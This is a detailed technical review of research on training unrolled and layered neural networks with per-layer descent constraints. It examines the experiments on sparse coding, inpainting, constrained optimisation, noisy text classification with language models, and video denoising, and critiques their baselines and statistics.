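Hadou and colleagues begin with a small demonstration on least-squares problems. A network trained without constraints produced estimates that moved in unrelated directions and came close to the minimum only in the last layer or two. When the researchers disturbed the estimate at the third step, the network's final output was farther from the minimum than its starting point. Gradient descent and a network trained with descent constraints both recovered from the same disturbance.

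### Two ways to measure a layer's progress

Let x be the input that specifies the problem, f the function to minimise, and y(l) the estimate after layer l. The gradient-norm constraint is

average of ‖∇f(y(l); x)‖ ≤ (1 − α) × average of ‖∇f(y(l − 1); x)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The gradient is zero at a minimum, and a program can compute it without knowing the solution. The distance constraint has the same form but uses ‖y(l) − y*‖, the distance to a solution y* that a conventional algorithm has found in advance.

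The gradient norm can fall sharply while the distance to the minimum falls only a little. For example, f = ½(100a² + b²) has its minimum at (0, 0). Moving from (1, 1) to (0, 1) reduces the gradient norm from about 100 to 1, but reduces the distance only from 1.41 to 1. Hadou and colleagues warn that, on a nonconvex problem, the gradient-norm constraint may push the network towards a different local minimum from the intended one.

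During training, Gaussian noise is added between the layers, and the noise gets weaker as the estimates approach the solution. The aim is to make each layer's step depend less on the path that led to it.

### Sparse coding

For sparse coding, the researchers trained a ten-layer version of Gregor and LeCun's learned ISTA (LISTA) on 32,000 greyscale images of 1,024 pixels each. The dictionary had 1,228 random patterns, and they computed a reference code for each image with 10,000 iterations of ISTA. They chose the distance constraint, with α = 0.05, because following the gradient of the reconstruction error alone could lead to codes that aren't sparse.

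On unshifted images, both networks reached the reference codes at the last layer. The intermediate layers of the unconstrained network barely changed the distance to the solution, while every layer of the constrained network reduced it. The constraints required only a 5% reduction per layer, which would leave 63% of the distance after nine layers, so a late layer could still have covered most of it. When Hadou and colleagues left only the first layer unconstrained, that layer moved the estimate away from the solution.

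Hadou and colleagues shifted the data by adding Gaussian noise to the test images, then ran ISTA again on the noisy versions. Each noisy image is therefore a new problem with its own correct code, and the network doesn't have to recover the clean image's code. The constrained network's error grew slowly with the noise. LISTA without constraints had a larger error at every noise level, and the difference widened as the noise increased. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

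The experiments also included two methods that train the layers one at a time, each with its own loss. One keeps training the earlier layers and the other freezes them. Both did worse than the constrained network under distribution shift. This is some evidence that losses on the intermediate layers aren't enough by themselves, although neither method trains all the layers together on a fixed-weight sum of losses.

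### Filling in missing parts of a face

The second task was inpainting. The network received 64 × 64 photographs of faces with the central 24 × 24 pixels missing, about 14% of the picture, and had to fill them in. Each of its five layers does the following:

1. Adjust the picture to match the visible pixels.
2. Convert it into a latent code with an invertible network called GLOW.
3. Shrink the code, which makes the picture more probable under the model.
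4. Convert the code back into a picture.

Hadou and colleagues imposed two gradient-norm constraints per layer, again with α = 0.05. One gradient is proportional to the mismatch on the visible pixels and the other to the length of the latent code. The starting estimate is the masked picture itself, which already matches the visible pixels. The constraint on those pixels would therefore require the first layer to reduce a mismatch of zero, an oddity that Hadou and colleagues don't discuss.

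On clean inputs, the constrained and unconstrained networks produced almost identical pictures. With Gaussian noise added to the inputs, both got worse, but the unconstrained network did so faster and distorted the facial features more. The target is still the clean photograph, so this task is closer to denoising than the sparse-coding test.

The improved robustness may come mostly from the constraint on the latent code, with steady descent from layer to layer contributing little. Noise probably lowers a picture's probability under the model, and this constraint pushes the layers towards more probable faces. Training with only one of the two constraints would help to separate these explanations, but Hadou and colleagues report no such test.

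### A network that trains other models

*Stochastic Unrolled Neural Networks* (Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro, 2026) applies the gradient-norm constraint to a network that outputs another model's weights. The optimisation problem is to minimise that model's training loss. A whole dataset is too large to use as input, so each layer receives the current weights and a small random batch of examples.

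In their test, 100 devices, each with its own data, together train the last layer of an image classifier, exchanging weights only with their neighbours. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) acknowledge in *Stochastic Unrolled Federated Learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the unrolled network is typically much larger than the model it trains, so the method best suits small models.

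The shift was a communication failure in which up to ten randomly chosen devices at each layer neither updated nor sent their weights. Hadou and colleagues report that the constrained network stayed more accurate than the unconstrained one. They also varied α from 0.001 to 0.5 with all devices working and found the same accuracy at the last layer throughout. Accuracy on unshifted tasks is therefore a poor guide to choosing α, because very small values did not produce steady progress and large values led to more constraint violations.

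This experiment tests a solver, even though the solver's output is a classifier. Its layers receive labelled examples as they run, and the shift affects the devices, not the images the finished classifier recognises.

### One network for solutions and one for multipliers

Many optimisation problems have constraints of their own. Constrained dual unrolling (CDU), the two-network method of Hadou and Ribeiro, handles these by imitating dual ascent, a classical algorithm that minimises the Lagrangian completely before each multiplier update. To solve one problem, CDU takes these steps:

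1. Start from random multipliers.
2. Run the primal network, whose layers move towards the solution that minimises the Lagrangian at these multipliers.
3. Run one layer of the dual network, which uses that solution to propose better multipliers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every dual layer, then run the primal network once more to get the answer.

CDU imposes a descent constraint on the primal layers and also requires each dual layer to reduce the violation of the optimisation problem's constraints. Both requirements apply on average over the training problems. Ordinary primal-dual steps adjust the multipliers for these requirements during training. These multipliers are separate from those that the dual network outputs.

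Hadou and Ribeiro train the two networks in turn so that the multipliers used to train the primal network stay up to date. They train the dual network for several passes with the primal network frozen, use the dual network's multipliers to train the primal network, and then repeat the cycle.

### Quadratic programs

A quadratic program has the form

minimise ½xᵀPx + qᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b

The gradient of its Lagrangian is Px + q + Aᵀλ, which can be computed from the problem itself. Hadou and Ribeiro used problems with 1,000 variables and 812 constraints. Their graph neural networks treat every variable and constraint as a node and pass information along edges defined by the entries of P and A. The layers share weights across nodes, so the trained networks can also be applied to larger problems.

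They trained on a few hundred problems for about four hours, with a retained factor of 0.5 for both networks. The baselines include the same two networks without descent constraints, and a smaller graph network trained to copy known solutions. The conventional methods are dual ascent and two standard solvers, OSQP and SCS, each stopped after the time that CDU needs. Averages over 100 test problems were:

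| Method | Objective gap | Mean violation | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 4.28% | 0.024% | 1.40% |
| Same networks, no descent constraints | 3.30% | 0.553% | 11.97% |
| Graph network trained on solutions | 0.59% | 0.188% | 5.03% |
| OSQP | 0.39% | 0.059% | 2.49% |
| SCS | 43.08% | 2.802% | 41.45% |
| Dual ascent | 71.69% | 3.010% | 46.41% |

The descent constraints cut the mean violation by a factor of 23 but slightly widened the objective gap. Part of this improvement seems to come from satisfying constraints by a margin. At an exact solution, a constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality. Hadou and Ribeiro measure how far each method departs from this rule, as a percentage of the objective. CDU's total is 4.08%, of which 3.57 points come from constraints that it satisfies by a margin. Its answers therefore tend to lie inside the permitted region, where violations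 are rare and the objective is a little worse. The margin can't explain the whole improvement, because the total without descent constraints is much higher, at 12.75%.

The dual layers probably miss some of their targets. If each of the 16 layers halved the violation, 0.0015% of the starting value would remain. The mean violation ended at 0.024%, so it would have had to start near 1,600%, whereas dual ascent, stopped early, had a mean violation of 3%.

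At this size, OSQP gives a much better objective value than CDU, with only slightly larger violations. CDU's advantage appears on larger problems. With 10,000 variables, it took about 0.5 seconds, while OSQP took 8.1 seconds to reach the same accuracy. These larger problems also differ from CDU's training data, which only included problems with 1,000 variables. CDU's errors stayed fairly stable as the number of variables and the ratio of constraints to variables increased, while OSQP got worse even with six times CDU's computing time. But Hadou and Ribeiro discuss this shift only in comparison with OSQP and SCS. That comparison shows that CDU copes with larger problems, but not that the descent constraints are the reason.

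A smaller experiment does make that comparison. In *Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, Hadou and Ribeiro (2025) trained networks on problems with 80 variables and 45 constraints. Ten of the variables were meant to be −1 or 1, but the networks solved an easier version that allowed any value in between. At test time, the number of variables, constraints or restricted variables was changed. In every shifted setting, the networks trained with constraints had better objective values and smaller violations than both the unconstrained networks and a supervised graph network. Each layer of the primal network was allowed to keep 98% of the gradient, so its 14 layers together had to remove only about 25%. Even weak constraints on training may therefore be enough to produce these gains.

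### Power allocation in wireless networks

In the second CDU experiment, 100 transmitters share a channel, each with its own receiver. Raising a transmitter's power gives its own receiver a faster connection but causes more interference for the other receivers. The aim is to maximise the total data rate while ensuring that half of the pairs, chosen at random, each reach at least 1.5 bits per second per hertz.

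On test networks like those in training, the mean violation was 0.06 with descent constraints and 0.153 without them. CDU took 0.97 milliseconds per network. WMMSE-ADMM, a conventional method, took 5.81 milliseconds to match CDU's data rate and violation.

The retained factor of 1.05 listed for this primal network makes more sense if it applies to the Lagrangian's value rather than its gradient. Hadou and Ribeiro allow either. The program minimises the negative of the total rate, so the Lagrangian is usually negative, and a factor of 1.05 would require its value to fall by 5%, for example from −100 to −105. They state that the quadratic programs used the gradient, but for the wireless problem they plot the Lagrangian's value, which makes this reading more likely.

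Each shifted test changed one of three settings: the minimum rate, the number of pairs, or the share of pairs with a minimum rate. CDU's violations stayed below those of the unconstrained version as the minimum rate rose, and grew more slowly as the number of pairs increased. CDU also kept a clear advantage when more pairs had a minimum rate. These results are again shown as curves, without a table.

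Raising the minimum rate also increased constraint violations by the conventional methods, which are not trained, so some of CDU's decline is due to the problems being harder. The comparison with the unconstrained version is still informative because both were tested on the same problems.

### Separating the constraints from the noise

The constrained networks for sparse coding, inpainting and CDU were all trained with noise added between layers, which might itself make a network robust. Only the sparse-coding experiment tests this. In it, Hadou and colleagues trained LISTA with the same noise schedule but no constraints. The noise made LISTA somewhat more robust to disturbances between its layers but did not significantly reduce its errors on shifted images. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the constrained network's advantage.

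Even this control may be imperfect, because the noise at each layer is proportional to the gradient there. The unconstrained network's estimates stay far from the solution until late, so its gradients are probably larger and it may have received more noise than the constrained network.

Hadou and colleagues attribute the robustness entirely to the constraints. Establishing this would also require a constrained network trained without noise, which none of these three experiments includes. But they also say that the noise helps generalisation when combined with the constraints, which suggests that both contribute.

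For CDU, Hadou and Ribeiro removed the descent constraints and kept the other settings the same, presumably including the noise, so the comparison measures the constraints' effect when noise is present. The experiment on the network that trains other models is the closest to a test without added noise, because the network's training problem contains no Gaussian noise. Its layers still receive random batches in training and in use.

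### Why classifiers are a harder case

Suppose a network has to find the y that minimises ½(y − x)² for a given x. The gradient with respect to y is y − x. A layer that subtracts half the gradient from y halves the gradient for every x, including values far outside the training data. The input contains everything needed to compute a good step, so the network can learn a rule that remains correct after a distribution shift.

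A film-review classifier has no such rule, because its layers don't have access to the correct label during use. They have to infer it from words that were associated with it in the training data, and these associations may fail when the words change.

A classifier's errors are also harder to interpret. ISTA computes a new reference code for each noisy image, so any distance between that code and the network's output is the network's error. A classifier's loss on a noisy review may instead be high because the noise destroyed information.

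Inpainting lies between these cases, because the visible pixels don't determine the missing ones. But its constraints still used quantities that a program can compute without knowing the correct answer, unlike the losses that Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues constrain.

The architecture may also matter. Guan and Davenport (2025), in *SGD Jittering*, cite evidence that networks built around an algorithm withstand perturbations better than black-box solvers, but they add that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in such networks is underexplored. With suitable weights, every LISTA layer is an ISTA step, which lowers the sparse-coding loss for any image. Constrained training can therefore move LISTA towards weights that are known to exist. No known weights would make every layer of a text classifier improve the prediction for every review.

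## Experiments on language models with noisy inputs

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues tested whether descent constraints help text classifiers even though the layers don't have the correct label when the classifier is in use. They did this mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent each word. The constraints clearly helped RoBERTa on film reviews, but had smaller or mixed effects on the other classifiers.

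### Models, tasks and noise

A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The experiments add independent Gaussian noise to each number in the embedding. The perturbation level γ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the clean embeddings. At γ = 1 the noise has the same variance as the clean embeddings, and at γ = 2 it has four times their variance.

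DistilBERT and RoBERTa start from weights pretrained on large amounts of text. The unrolled transformer (UT) has three to nine layers and starts from random weights, except for its word embeddings, which come from DistilBERT. The experiments train each model to label film reviews from the IMDb dataset and to assign one of three labels to each sentence pair in MNLI.

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained every model at six noise levels from 0 to 1, with and without constraints. They count test noise up to the training level as in-distribution and anything stronger as out-of-distribution. At each level, the constrained and unconstrained models were trained with the same noise, so the noise alone can't explain a difference between them.

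This kind of shift could be useful for privacy. Users could add noise to the embeddings on their own devices, so that the company running the model never receives the exact text. More noise gives more privacy, and a classifier that works at many noise levels would let each user choose how much to add. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues leave a fuller study of this to future work.

### Accuracy over the whole range of noise

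Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues summarize each curve of accuracy against γ by the area under it. They state that the test noise runs from 0 to 1, but most of their areas exceed 1, which is impossible over that range because accuracy is at most 1. In their conference slides, they plot accuracy up to γ = 2.0, and in one figure up to 2.5. Even 2.0 looks slightly too short, because the largest area, 1.874, would then mean an average accuracy of 94%, yet RoBERTa with the same training noise scored only about 75% at γ = 1.65 in a separate test. The true range is probably between 2 and 2.5, so a difference of 0.1 in area corresponds to four or five percentage points of average accuracy.

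The table summarises all 72 comparisons. Each one pairs a constrained with an unconstrained model of the same depth and training noise.

| Model and task | Comparisons | Constrained model better | Average difference in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 6 | 6 | +0.101 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 6 | 5 | +0.033 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 6 | 5 | +0.021 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 6 | 4 | +0.005 |
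| UT, film reviews | 24 | 14 | +0.001 |
| UT, MNLI | 24 | 23 | +0.004 |

The constrained model had the larger area in 57 of the 72 comparisons, but this count overstates the evidence. Two thirds of the comparisons involve UT, where no difference exceeds 0.012, or about half a percentage point of accuracy. The 23 wins on MNLI suggest a real but tiny effect in a model that gets fewer than half the answers right.

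Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from constrained training. RoBERTa gains more than DistilBERT on both tasks, but the two models also differ in depth and pretraining. RoBERTa may also gain more because ordinary training leaves its loss high until the last few layers, so the constraints have more to change.

Adding layers alone did not help UT. According to the out-of-distribution theorem, the best loss on shifted data should approach its bound as the number of layers grows. But on film reviews, when constrained UT was trained without noise, its area fell from 1.719 with three layers to 1.672 with nine. The area for unconstrained UT also fell, from 1.707 to 1.670.

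### Five searches against five seeds

Each constrained result is the best of five runs in a Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings. Each unconstrained result is the best of five runs that differ only in random seed. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues chose this design to give both methods the same number of attempts. They note that the constrained text models were sensitive to the settings of the dual step.

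Giving both methods the same number of attempts can still favour one of them. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the area has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds and 0.05 across settings. Then the best of five is about 0.023 above average for the unconstrained model and 0.058 for the constrained one. This 0.035 difference would appear even if the two methods were equally good on average, and it is larger than every average in the table except RoBERTa's on film reviews. These standard deviations are invented, and poor settings could also lower the constrained model's average. A fairer design would have also searched over the settings of ordinary training, such as the step size, which was the same for all models.

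Differences of about 0.05 may be partly chance. As the training noise rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, the area for unconstrained RoBERTa on film reviews goes from 1.702 to 1.642 to 1.708, and more training noise should not cause such a dip. The largest difference, 1.797 for constrained against 1.651 for unconstrained RoBERTa without training noise, is harder to attribute to chance. Constrained RoBERTa also varied less, staying between 1.778 and 1.797 at the four lowest noise levels.

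### Constraints without training noise

Adding noise to the training data is a simple and common way to make a network robust. Comparing models trained without noise and with γ = 1 shows how much each method contributes:

| Model and task | ERM, no noise | Constraints, no noise | ERM, γ = 1 | Constraints, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 1.651 | 1.797 | 1.824 | 1.874 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1.544 | 1.532 | 1.756 | 1.783 |
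| DistilBERT, film reviews | 1.608 | 1.583 | 1.745 | 1.789 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 1.064 | 1.052 | 1.405 | 1.408 |
| UT (3 layers), film reviews | 1.707 | 1.719 | 1.731 | 1.736 |
| UT (3 layers), MNLI | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.933 | 0.935 |

Without training noise, the constraints made three of the four pretrained classifiers slightly worse. The exception was RoBERTa on film reviews, where constraints alone gave a larger area than ERM with training noise of up to 0.8. Only ERM at γ = 1 did better.

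In every other row, training noise improved ERM by more than the constraints did. For DistilBERT on MNLI, noise added 0.341 to the area, and the constraints added a further 0.003. Anyone who can predict the type of noise would therefore usually gain more by training on it than by using the constraints. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues point out that the two methods can be combined. Their benefits partly overlap, however. For RoBERTa on film reviews, noise alone added 0.173 and constraints alone 0.146, but both together added 0.223.

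The area understates some of these gains because it includes the in-distribution range, where the two versions perform about equally. For models trained at γ = 1, this range makes up 40–50% of the total. If the whole difference of 0.050 for RoBERTa arises under stronger noise, the constrained model is three to five points more accurate there.

### Uniform noise, misspellings and missing words

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on film reviews with two other disturbances. In the first, the noise on each number in the embeddings is uniform between −√3 × γ and √3 × γ. Its standard deviation is γ, which matches the Gaussian noise if the clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 1. The constrained model's accuracy again fell more slowly.

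The uniform-noise result adds little to the Gaussian one. The first layer computes weighted sums over hundreds of numbers, and a sum of many independent uniform errors is almost exactly Gaussian, so the two kinds of noise are nearly indistinguishable after one matrix multiplication.

The second disturbance changes the text itself. It replaces each character with a random one with probability p and deletes each word with the same probability, to imitate errors in scanned or transcribed text. Constrained RoBERTa was more accurate at every level tested, up to p = 0.30. At that level, a five-letter word has a 0.7⁶, or 12%, chance of surviving intact, compared with 53% at p = 0.1.

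The test with misspelt and missing words is the most informative of the three, because these errors change the embeddings very differently from independent noise on each of their coordinates. But it covers only one model and one task, the ones for which the constraints already worked best.

All these disturbances damage the input at random. None changes the topic, style or kind of writer, as happens when a classifier trained on film reviews is applied to restaurant reviews. MNLI has a second evaluation set from genres missing from its training data, which would have made a natural shift easy to test, but the published MNLI results cover only changes in noise.

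### Changing the reduction rate

The search over settings doesn't affect the ablation, an experiment that varies one setting and holds the others fixed. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film reviews at γ = 1, with three seeds for each reduction rate α. At a test noise of 1.65, accuracy rose from 65% at α = 0 to over 75% at α = 0.5, though it varied more between seeds at this noise level than at lower ones. At γ = 0 and γ = 1.05, accuracy hardly changed. They report a small loss of in-distribution accuracy, about 0.03% in one place and less than 0.3% in another.

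A ten-point gain with other settings fixed is better evidence than the best-of-five comparisons, but it does not compare constrained training with ERM. This is because even at α = 0, the constraints still require that no layer raise the loss, and ERM has no such requirement.

The highest rates are also impossible to satisfy. With α = 0.5, each of RoBERTa's 24 layers would have to halve the loss, reducing it by a factor of 17 million overall. Training could proceed only because resilient relaxation, with β = 1, let the layers miss their targets. The most robust model in the ablation therefore violated its constraints, so the theory's guarantees for feasible networks don't explain its success.

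We can estimate what such a model minimises by supposing that the loss is 0.2 after every layer. At α = 0.5, the limit for each layer is 0.1, so the loss exceeds it by 0.1, and with β = 1 each multiplier settles at 0.1. The weight on each intermediate loss is then 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Over the 23 intermediate layers, these weights add up to about 1.1, the same as the weight on the final loss. At α = 0, the same losses satisfy the constraints exactly, so the multipliers are zero and the model minimises only the final loss.

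In this example, raising α has the same effect as training the intermediate layers more strongly to predict the answer. The ablation therefore can't separate the benefit of steady descent from the benefit of having any loss on the intermediate layers.

### Individual reviews

For self-correction to make a model robust, its layers would have to improve each disturbed prediction. Constrained RoBERTa fell short of this, lowering the loss on only 70.8% of layer steps. For a typical review, the loss rose on about seven of the 24 steps.

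Most steps make progress, which partly supports the comparison with a descent algorithm. But Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues give no comparable figure for an unconstrained RoBERTa, whose loss may also fall on many steps. A more direct test would be to perturb a review's representation halfway through the network and measure whether the later layers bring the prediction back, as Hadou and colleagues did for least-squares problems. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues say that enforcing descent for every example remains difficult.

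### Llama 3.1 8B

To test a much larger model, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with example answers. They list settings for LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained both versions for two passes through the data, with a noise level of 0.25. On held-out examples, the constrained model predicted the next token more accurately than the other version as the noise increased, up to γ = 1.5, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text.

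They then had both models answer the prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model, here GPT-5, picks the better of two answers. The win rates are corrected for answer length because judges tend to prefer longer answers. The constrained model won 50% of the comparisons without noise and 69.93% at γ = 1.5. If they used the benchmark's standard 805 prompts, the sampling error is less than two points, which is too small to explain the increase. The result could still depend on the particular training runs, since the comparison seems to involve one model of each kind.

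The noise in this test affects every token, including those the model has just written, so an early mistake can disrupt the rest of the answer. In the published example, the prompt asks for the pieces of a reinforcement learning system that can learn to play Atari games. The unconstrained model lists a keyboard, monitors and mice, then starts writing "moose". The constrained model writes two fluent sentences about rewarding an agent, but it never lists the pieces. A judge would reasonably prefer the second answer, though it isn't good. The win rate measures which model fails less badly, and doesn't show that either is usable at this noise level. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues say that the effects on practical tasks need more study.

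### Could any loss on the intermediate layers do the same?

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues compare their models only with ERM, not with deep supervision, an older and simpler method that gives the intermediate losses fixed weights instead of multipliers. If deep supervision made RoBERTa equally robust, the descent requirement, the multipliers and the reference loss would be unnecessary.

Early-exit networks are a ready-made baseline. They have classifiers at several layers, so they can stop early on easy inputs and save computing time. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) distinguishes joint training, in which the exits and the main network are trained together, from separate training. Only joint training could change the last layer's prediction, because adding exits to a finished network does not change its weights.

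*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) gives a typical formula for joint training. The loss after layer i gets a weight proportional to i:

(1 × F(1) + 2 × F(2) + … + L × F(L)) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

With 24 layers, the last layer's share is 8% and the first 12 layers' combined share is 26%. Using this formula with the shared readout of Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues would require no new settings.

Other schemes do need tuning. *GET* (2026), on outlining structures in medical images, tested weights above and below 0.5 for an intermediate loss and obtained the best results at 0.5 on both datasets. A fair comparison would therefore tune the loss weight for deep supervision separately. Deep supervision is also used in unrolled networks. *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* (2026) adds losses on five randomly chosen intermediate layers in each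 batch to stabilise training and stop the intermediate estimates from drifting.

It is less clear whether deep supervision makes a network robust. The closest test is an image classification study by Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*. They added six early exits to two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-56, and trained each network jointly with its exits. They then tested the networks on small photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression.

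Initially, each image left the network at the first exit that classified it correctly. On damaged images in ten classes, ResNet-56 with exits reached 80.1% accuracy under this rule, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary ResNet-56. On clean images the figures were 96.3% and 91.2%. But the rule requires knowing the correct answer, and it gives the network seven chances to be right, counting the last layer. With rules that can work in practice, such as leaving once an exit's confidence is high enough, accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than at the last layer of the same network.

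For descent constraints, the relevant comparison is between the last layer of a network trained with exits and that of an ordinary network. The published table compares the ordinary network only with the exit rule that uses the correct answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Mehra and colleagues identify a problem that descent constraints might reduce. On damaged images, later exits more often misclassified images that an earlier exit had classified correctly. They call for training methods that keep a prediction correct once it is correct, and descent constraints push in this direction on average. Based on their study, it would be useful to measure how often a later layer of RoBERTa turns a correct prediction on a noisy review into a wrong one when the model is trained with constraints, with fixed weights and with ERM.

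Early-exit training doesn't prevent large drops in performance under a natural shift. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), an early-exit ResNet-34 trained on photographs scored 78.9% on new photographs and 36.0% on clip art of the same classes. An ordinary network might have done even worse, and without that comparison we can't tell much from the drop about the value of the exits. *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025) attributes a gain of 0.59% in segmentation quality to deep supervision, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. That gain could come from better fitting as well as from robustness, and the paper credits the method with faster training.

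Exits may even make a network more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. *NEO-KD* (2023) warns that when exits are strongly correlated, an image altered to fool one can more easily fool the others, and it adds training to counteract this. The readout that Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues share across layers could plausibly increase this correlation, though random noise is a much milder test than an attack.

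There are also reasons to think intermediate losses could help. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) finds that features from intermediate layers are generally less sensitive to distribution shift than those from the last layer. Training the early layers to predict the answer might make the final prediction depend more on such features. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) finds that the first layers of a network become robust early in ordinary training and lose this robustness later. Stabilising those layers improved robustness to damaged images. A loss on the early layers might also stabilise them, whether its weight is fixed or comes from a multiplier, but neither study tests this.

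Two more experiments would do much to distinguish between the explanations for RoBERTa. The first would use fixed weights from the start, tuned with the same number of runs as the constraints. The second would take the average multipliers from a finished constrained run and train a new network with them as fixed weights. If this network were as robust as the constrained one, the benefit would come from the weights, and adjusting them during training would only be a convenient way to find them.

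## Experiments on video denoising

Descent constraints should suit video denoising better than text classification, because a noisy frame still shows most of the scene. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained three kinds of transformer to denoise video. The constrained networks had a lower average error in 74 of 105 settings, but the results vary a lot between architectures and depths.

### The task and the networks

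The footage comes from CUHK Avenue, UCSD Anomaly Detection and ShanghaiTech Campus, three datasets built for spotting unusual events in surveillance video. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each frame and measure its level γ as they do for text. They train at five levels from 0 to 0.15 and test at nine levels from 0.01 to 1.5, so the strongest test noise is ten times the strongest training noise. They report results for each dataset separately and change only the noise, whereas training on Avenue and testing on UCSD would also have changed the scene.

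The three architectures are:

- **UT**, with three, five or seven layers. Yang and colleagues derived it in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (2022) by finding an energy function that each layer's computation lowers. Each layer mixes patches that resemble each other, applies a linear map and replaces negative numbers with zero.
- **DUST** (Deep Unfolded Sequential Transformer), also with three, five or seven layers. It extends sparse coding to video, with a learned dictionary. Each layer mixes similar codes and then applies a step like ISTA's to the result.
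- **ViT**, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers and pretrained weights. It handles each frame separately.

Every DUST layer receives the noisy video as input, so its later layers, unlike those of UT and ViT, can still use the video to correct their estimate.

The energy functions behind UT and DUST differ from the loss that the descent constraints apply to. DUST's energy, for example, measures how well the codes reproduce the noisy video, while the constrained loss measures the distance to the clean video. A DUST layer could therefore lower its energy while moving its output further from the clean video.

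The error measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the output and the clean picture. The printed formula sums the squared differences over each image's pixels instead of averaging them, but the size of the training losses and a plot in decibels suggest an average per pixel on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. An RMSE of 14 would then mean that pixels are typically off by about 14 brightness levels.

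The full results table gives the mean RMSE over the nine test levels. For networks trained with noise, two or three of these levels are in-distribution, so a lower mean can also come from better reconstruction of lightly disturbed video. Leaving all the noise in would give a mean RMSE of 0.48 times the standard deviation of the clean pixels. If that standard deviation were 50, the mean would be 24, not far above the mean of about 19 for many DUST networks trained on clean video.

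### Nine pairs at one noise level

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues' main figure covers networks trained at γ = 0.13. For each architecture and dataset, they chose the depth with the lowest validation error. By their count, the constrained network did better in five of the nine cases, about equally well in three, and slightly worse in one (UT on Avenue). On UCSD, all three constrained networks had lower errors at γ = 1 and above. On ShanghaiTech, constrained UT was worse at low noise and better above about γ = 0.75.

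The full table doesn't quite match this summary. At the same training level, constrained UT has the lower mean error on Avenue at all three depths, for example 12.55 against 13.36 with seven layers. Constrained UT could still be slightly worse at high noise, because the table averages over all test levels. On ShanghaiTech, ERM has the lower error, with 11.54 for unconstrained UT at its best depth and 13.43 for constrained UT.

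### All the settings

Each row below covers 15 comparisons, one for each dataset and training level. The last column is the median amount by which the constrained network's RMSE was lower.

| Network | Layers | Constrained network better | Median reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUST | 3 | 10 of 15 | 0.07 |
| DUST | 5 | 13 of 15 | 0.53 |
| DUST | 7 | 11 of 15 | 4.95 |
| UT | 3 | 14 of 15 | 0.54 |
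| UT | 5 | 9 of 15 | 0.45 |
| UT | 7 | 5 of 15 | −0.41 |
| ViT | 12 | 12 of 15 | 0.33 |

Most errors lie between 10 and 20, so the typical difference is a few percent, except for seven-layer DUST. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread between seeds, making it hard to tell whether such small differences are due to chance.

Two sets of ViT figures look odd. At zero training noise, the table gives the same errors for Avenue and ShanghaiTech, 11.577 with constraints and 12.124 without. Two datasets are unlikely to match to three decimal places in both cases, so one pair is probably a copying error. Leaving it out changes the count to 73 of 104. On UCSD, both versions of ViT have errors above 23 at a training noise level of 0.13, but below 19 at 0.11 and below 15 at 0.15. Since the errors rise in both versions, the constraints are unlikely to be the cause.

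The constrained networks did best near γ = 0.15, the noise level used in the single search that supplied their settings. They were better in 34 of 42 comparisons (81%) at training noise levels of 0.13 and 0.15, and in 40 of 63 (63%) at the three lower levels. Tuning at each level might therefore have given better results than the table shows.

As with text, adding noise to the training data usually helped more than the constraints did. In 18 of the 21 combinations of architecture, depth and dataset, an unconstrained network trained at γ = 0.15 had a lower error than a constrained network trained on clean video. The three exceptions are all DUST networks with five or seven layers.

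With seven layers and a training level of 0.15, constrained DUST had a mean error of 14.33 on Avenue, compared with 30.62 for the unconstrained version. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues observe that this advantage was largest at low test noise and shrank as the noise grew. Much of it therefore comes from the unconstrained network's poor reconstruction of even lightly disturbed video, rather than from the constrained network's performance under strong noise.

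With seven-layer UT on ShanghaiTech at a training noise level of 0.09, the constrained network had higher error than the unconstrained network at low noise and lower error at high noise. Its mean error was higher, at 16.29 against 13.57. The conference poster by Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues shows curves for DUST on Avenue and UT on ShanghaiTech under the caption "Constraints improve robustness". If the curves come from these runs, as the matching panels in the paper suggest, the caption oversimplifies both results.

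### Does depth help?

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues report that adding layers improves constrained networks under strong noise but not unconstrained ones, and they see this as support for their convergence theorem. For example, when DUST is trained on clean UCSD video with constraints, its mean error falls from 19.2 with three layers to 17.5 with five and 14.4 with seven. Without constraints, the error stays between 19.3 and 19.5. The loss also falls steadily from layer to layer in the constrained networks, as intended, but not in the unconstrained ones.

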